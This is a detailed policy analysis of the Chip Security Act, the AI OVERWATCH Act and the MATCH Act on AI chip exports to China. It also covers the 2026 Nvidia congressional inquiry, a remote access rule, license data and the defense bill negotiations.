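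By March 2026 the committee had softened the Chip Security Act. A *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, had already narrowed one of the bill's goals from stopping "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips to stopping their diversion. The text the committee approved no longer required location verification and instead let Commerce choose among mechanisms including on-site audits, legal attestations and location checks.

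| | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably detect diversion, as far as practicable |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Nvidia opposed the location requirement largely on security grounds. The bill's May 2025 text also directed Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work, which could include disabling them remotely. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that a "kill switch" or back door would give hackers access and damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' proposals to track chips, though the committee had not yet voted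 on the bill.

But a chip can respond to a location check without having a shutdown mechanism. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argued that a delay-based check could protect customers' privacy because the chip would not need to send any other data. The dispute over feasibility also narrowed. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking was technically possible. Nvidia's statement does not resolve the security objection or show that every chip already sold could run the check.

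The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga and Moolenaar presented the bill as carrying out Trump's AI Action Plan.

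The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office had no reason to include what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, because budget law does not treat the conditions of an export license as a mandate on business.

Some AI safety advocates thought the revised bill was too weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could let a buyer move evidence before inspectors arrived, and that stronger mechanisms might take about four years to become mandatory. The bill also let Commerce choose whether to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wanted this record to be mandatory because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. China hawks wanted tracking mainly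 to preserve an American lead, but both groups supported the same kind of check.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's own bill, H.R. 6875, would cover the sales that BIS approves. It began as a system for Congress to review those sales. By the markup on January 21, 2026, Mast had added a ban on the strongest chips. In June, he filed a version of the text as a proposed amendment to the next defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the thresholds.

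A data center chip is "covered" if it meets BIS's existing thresholds for total processing performance (TPP), or if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second. The second test brings in the H20, which falls below the first. A chip is "restricted", and BIS must refuse the license, if its TPP is 21,000 or more or if it is unusually dense. Approximate figures for some leading chips show where the lines fall:

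| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Congressional review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Congressional review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Congressional review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Refusal |

BIS must also refuse any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that reaches its older thresholds, which start at a TPP of 4,800 for most designs. This would stop Nvidia from building a new chip just under the 21,000 limit. A new chip like the H20, with modest computing power and fast memory, would be reviewed instead of refused.

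The rules would apply to buyers located or headquartered in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state designates. The bill would cancel existing licenses for such sales and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could not change the thresholds for another 24 months, so members described the Blackwell ban as lasting two years. To speed sales elsewhere, the bill would exempt approved American cloud companies from some license requirements if they kept control of the chips.

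For each covered sale, BIS would send the proposed license to the committee and Senate Banking at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during the summer. Congress could then block the license by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Mast modeled this process on the review of arms sales that Congress has conducted since 1976. He said he should have no say over chips for video games, but that these chips would shape future warfare. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under the arms-sale system, as Khawam notes, and none has stopped a sale.

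The president can veto such a resolution, and would have good reason to if his administration had approved the sale. With every seat filled and voting, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The 2024 elections gave Democrats 215 House seats and, with allied independents, 47 Senate seats. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 75 House Republicans and 20 Republican senators to join them.

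Arms-sale review works mostly through informal consultation. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale weeks before the formal notice, and generally waits if a chair or ranking member objects. The bill does not provide for such an arrangement, and an administration that opposes the bill's purpose may not adopt one voluntarily.

The bill's certification requirement could matter more than the vote in Congress. BIS would have to certify to Congress that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. The Defense Department already lists Tencent, one of the likeliest buyers of the H200, as a Chinese military company. BIS would find it hard to certify this honestly for Tencent, so the bill could block that sale without a vote.

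Sacks endorsed a social media post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, objected at the markup that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the review to come at the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production.

In the days before the markup, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in very similar posts, two of which contained the same typo. Several of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts. Huang opposed the bill publicly, but no one has shown that Nvidia funded the campaign.

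The committee approved the bill by 42 to 2, with Issa voting present. Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, voted no without explaining why. Meeks voted for it although he would have preferred to ban the H200 outright. Republicans rejected an amendment from Amo declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Mast said the amendment would disregard the conditions his bill placed on those sales. Both parties had just agreed to restrict such sales, so the split was over criticizing a decision Trump had already made.

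The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) listed FDD Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, among the bill's supporters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these sales because it competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

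Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the ban, the certification and the 30-day wait but omits the joint resolution. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced, would have given the resolution a fast track through the Senate. Mast's June amendment kept the resolution but dropped the fast track, so opponents could use Senate procedure to keep the resolution from reaching the president before the 30 days ran out.

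## The Nvidia inquiry and the defense bill, July to December 2026

In July 2026, Senate leaders added three chip bills to their version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a version of each. Inclusion in the Senate text did not guarantee that they would become law. The GAIN AI Act had been in the Senate's version a year earlier but was dropped in the final negotiations.

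The Senate version of AI OVERWATCH was milder than Mast's. It cut the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the office's announcement, presented the bill as writing Trump's existing policy into law. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert chip factories' capacity, violate existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. The announcement did not mention the certification about a buyer's support for China's military in Mast's bill, which was the provision most likely to stop a sale to Tencent.

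The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favor, MeriTalk reported. The Senate bill had stalled after Democrats who objected to its cost and to the Iran war voted against opening debate. In June, Mast had filed AI OVERWATCH as an amendment to the House bill, but in late August supporters were still pressing House leaders to accept all three measures in the final text.

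### Who opposed the provisions

The White House had taken no public position on the three bills in mid-July. By late August, both it and the technology industry opposed them, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise in support of the bills. The bills therefore divided the right, as AI OVERWATCH had in January.

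Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Elizabeth Warren warned that the companies' profits could override national security. In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill without the chip measures. He argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

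Beijing objected as soon as the Senate's plans became public. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said that markets and companies' choices had shaped global supply chains and that "arbitrary disruption" served no one's interest, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). This complaint applies best to the MATCH Act, the only one of the three measures aimed at what Dutch and Japanese companies sell.

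### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, H.R. 8170, on April 2, 2026, to stop Chinese chipmakers from buying abroad the equipment that American companies may not sell them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, along with 21 others, most of them on export controls. Only two of the 21 drew more opposition, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In a committee statement (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), Mast said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years.

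At the markup, Baumgartner presented a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would give the administration 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment and the advanced-chip plants in China and other adversary countries. Broadly, equipment would qualify if no adversary country made it in large volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

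Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask allies to adopt two kinds of controls. The first would cover chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, so that a company could not order a machine for an older plant and move it to an advanced one. The second would cover nearly everything sold to the listed plants, and governments would refuse licenses by default.

After 240 days the administration would have to tell the committee and Senate Banking which allies had not complied. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to exports from those countries. It could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the allies were taking concrete steps. It could lift the controls for an ally that later complied. The act would expire after five years.

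The bill reaches foreign companies through its definition of covered items. These include foreign products with any controlled American content, whereas BIS normally ignores up to 25 percent in exports to China. They also include products containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, which could describe almost any modern machine. Commerce could also restrict essential parts. The bill names deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML makes in San Diego for its lithography machines.

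The revised text was narrower than the original. According to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a draft in mid-April, Baumgartner had dropped countrywide limits on cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan make them. Baumgartner kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. He also kept a ban on foreign sales to plants of SMIC and two Chinese memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, where Washington already prohibited American tools.

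The argument over servicing concerned machines that Chinese plants already owned. Lithography and etching tools need regular maintenance to keep their output from declining. American toolmakers could not service equipment in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* called "a major gap in export controls". The Senate bill sought a policy of denying servicing licenses. Baumgartner's revision required a license but dropped the policy of denial, according to Freifeld. But a reporting clause in the revised text required the administration to certify that it reviewed servicing applications under "the same standard", apparently the presumption of denial that applied to sales.

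American toolmakers complained, fairly, that they lost business to competitors under looser rules. A firm deadline would also give the Dutch and Japanese governments a reason to act, which three years of talks had not done. But those governments might resent American jurisdiction over their companies and stop cooperating on other controls. ASML told investors that China would provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government would be giving up a lot.

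### Megaspeed and the return of Jensen Huang

In November an investigation of Nvidia overshadowed the lobbying. The investigation concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought Nvidia chips. BIS was investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore's government was investigating Alice Huang, a businesswoman connected with the company.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, amid reports about a personal relationship. Five days later Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had voluntarily agreed to interviews. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) said the inquiry concerned the roles of Nvidia and "a potential Chinese intelligence asset" in Chinese access to advanced chips. The announcement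 did not name the person or present any evidence.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, apparently after Trump joined its meeting to argue for him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). Meeks and three other senior Democrats wrote to Trump the next day, asking when he had learned of Huang's relationship with "a suspected agent of the Chinese government". Trump had first denied hearing of the security risks in May, then said they "could have been mentioned". ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said the department had "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime.

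The three bills had been in the Senate text since July, so the affair was not the reason for their inclusion, but it probably made them harder to remove. Nvidia had led the opposition, and its chief executive now had to answer questions about smuggling, which the company had long played down.

### The remote access rule

BIS released its rule on remote access within days of Huang's resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. Rules this complex usually take longer than that to write, so the scandal may have sped up the release without prompting the rule itself.

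The rule requires licenses for chips bound for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, but only above 12 million TPP, or roughly 330 Blackwell B200s, so a Chinese company can still rent less than that. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the data center's customers. A later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval. Only a statute could prevent that or clearly extend BIS's authority to American data centers.

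Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further restrictions on Nvidia chip exports. After traveling to Asia with Trump, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Mast's release of license data

On November 19, the day the rule took effect, Mast published licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The records showed requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, or about 26 percent. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed public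 disclosure in ECRA's history.

Approved chips were not necessarily shipped. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. Mast's announcement also did not account for the requests for the other 2.5 million chips, which BIS may have refused, returned or still been reviewing. The 26 percent is therefore not an approval rate of the kind McCaul and BIS argued over in 2023.

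The approved total is close to BIS's cap on H200 sales, which Khawam had put at nearly 900,000 chips. If most of the approvals were for H200s, BIS had already licensed about as many as its own rule allowed. The comparison is rough because Mast's figure includes AMD's chips and Khawam's is an estimate.

Mast's legal authority for the release is less clear than the announcement's title suggests. Under ECRA, the full committee, not the chair, decides whether to publish information that companies submitted in confidence. The announcement said that Mast "exercised his authorities" under the act but did not mention a committee decision. McCaul had published licensing figures in 2023 with Meeks's support, but those were totals, which reveal much less about individual companies.

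### Two accounts of the interviews

Huang spoke to the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China behind closed doors on December 1. Both parties reported that he had retreated from his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but they differed on how far. Republicans wrote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Meeks said that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Two days later, Huang acknowledged at a public Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which supports Meeks's version.

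The two accounts otherwise had little in common. Republicans focused on what Jensen Huang did not know or recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company and why it had stopped selling to it. They reported that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his devices in China at least once. Jensen Huang told them he had not known that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology or that China's military used its chips. He said he deferred to the government on security questions. Mast said the testimony showed "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

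Democrats focused on the White House. In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), Meeks said the administration had solicited a donation from Nvidia for Trump's White House ballroom, and that Nvidia gave it shortly before Trump allowed H200 sales. He also said the White House had advised Huang to be "thoughtful" in his answers, and that Huang regularly deleted his text messages. Trump had said that an investigation cleared Huang, but Huang told the committee that no one from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff.

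Huang confirmed that Nvidia gave $25 million but said his conversations about donations and export controls were "completely independent and unrelated", ABC News reported. The timing gives the committee a reason to ask for records but does not establish that the donation influenced the decision.

Teter's interview on December 2 added detail about how BIS makes policy. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler of BIS sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several American agencies, at Kessler's request. Regulators often ask whether buyers can meet a condition before imposing it, but these conditions were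 meant to constrain the buyers who edited them, and ECRA gave critics of the sales no right to comment.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports had linked to smuggling. He questioned whether diversion within China mattered. That view conflicts with the reason for checking buyers, which is that a chip licensed for an internet company could end up with the military.

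Teter testified that he had ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. He had also asked BIS enforcement officials about their investigation, and they replied that sharing such information would be "highly unusual". Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". He added that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The Chip Security Act would address this kind of case by requiring exporters to report credible signs of diversion.

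Meeks said that Teter had contradicted much of Huang's testimony. According to Meeks, Teter had rejected the government's 25 percent share of H200 sales as illegal and unconstitutional when the idea first came up, and officials then found a way to impose it by regulation. Huang denied that it was a revenue share or an agreement and said, "It's a regulation." The committee had not released Teter's transcript by December 6, so the parties' summaries were the main public record of what he said.

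### The deal on the three bills

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the negotiated terms, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

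| Bill | Committee's version | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blackwell ban of two years; 30-day review of other sales | Ban of at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other licenses; limits on remote access overseas |
| Chip Security Act | A mechanism to detect diversion, chosen by Commerce | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | 240 days for allies to act | 150 days for allies to act; a license for servicing, not a ban |

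If the shorter ban runs from a signature in late December 2026, it could end around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. A two-year ban would have covered nearly all of his remaining term. Congress could extend the ban or use the 30-day review to oppose individual licenses, but blocking a license over Trump's veto would still take two-thirds of both houses.

Negotiators restored the 150-day deadline from the original U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) but kept the softer approach to servicing. Japan and the Netherlands took roughly six and seven months, respectively, to put their controls into force after the January 2023 agreement. The new deadline gives them about five months, and this time they have not agreed in advance. The U.S. government may therefore have to choose in mid-2027 between applying its own controls to allied companies and finding a reason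 to wait.

The reported remote access provision, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supported, targets Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centers. It would give BIS's November approach a firmer legal basis. Whether it also covers rentals inside the United States depends on the final wording.

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the Senate hearing with Huang. Warren, who supported all three bills, told the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his GAIN AI Act and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" The question suggests that Huang had come to accept some of the restrictions, though he said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to. Nvidia had announced that week that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence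 software, which can track processors for government audits. The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is impractical, but it does less to stop smugglers, who have good reason not to run the software.

Bloomberg reported that leaders might release the defense package within days. Both houses would still have to pass it, and Trump would have to accept restrictions that his Treasury secretary had called unnecessary two weeks earlier. A veto would put the whole package at risk. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

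### Meeks's plans for 2027

Meeks told ABC News on December 6 that the interviews were "only the beginning". He said Huang had agreed to make Nvidia's employees and records available and possibly to appear again. Meeks was looking into Nvidia's compliance, but he also wanted to know why the administration had not vetted H200 applications more carefully and rejected them, and why it had not adopted new rules against smuggling. As chair he can schedule hearings, and he can seek subpoenas if Commerce officials are less willing to appear than Huang was.

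Meeks will also decide which bills the committee takes up. Under Mast, the committee never marked up his proposal to ban H200 sales outright, and he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In April, the committee voted 44 to 0 to approve another of his bills, which would speed up export license processing. But export controls will compete with other business. Meeks told ABC News that his first priority was to end the war in Iran, and that he would begin work on a war powers resolution "immediately from day one".
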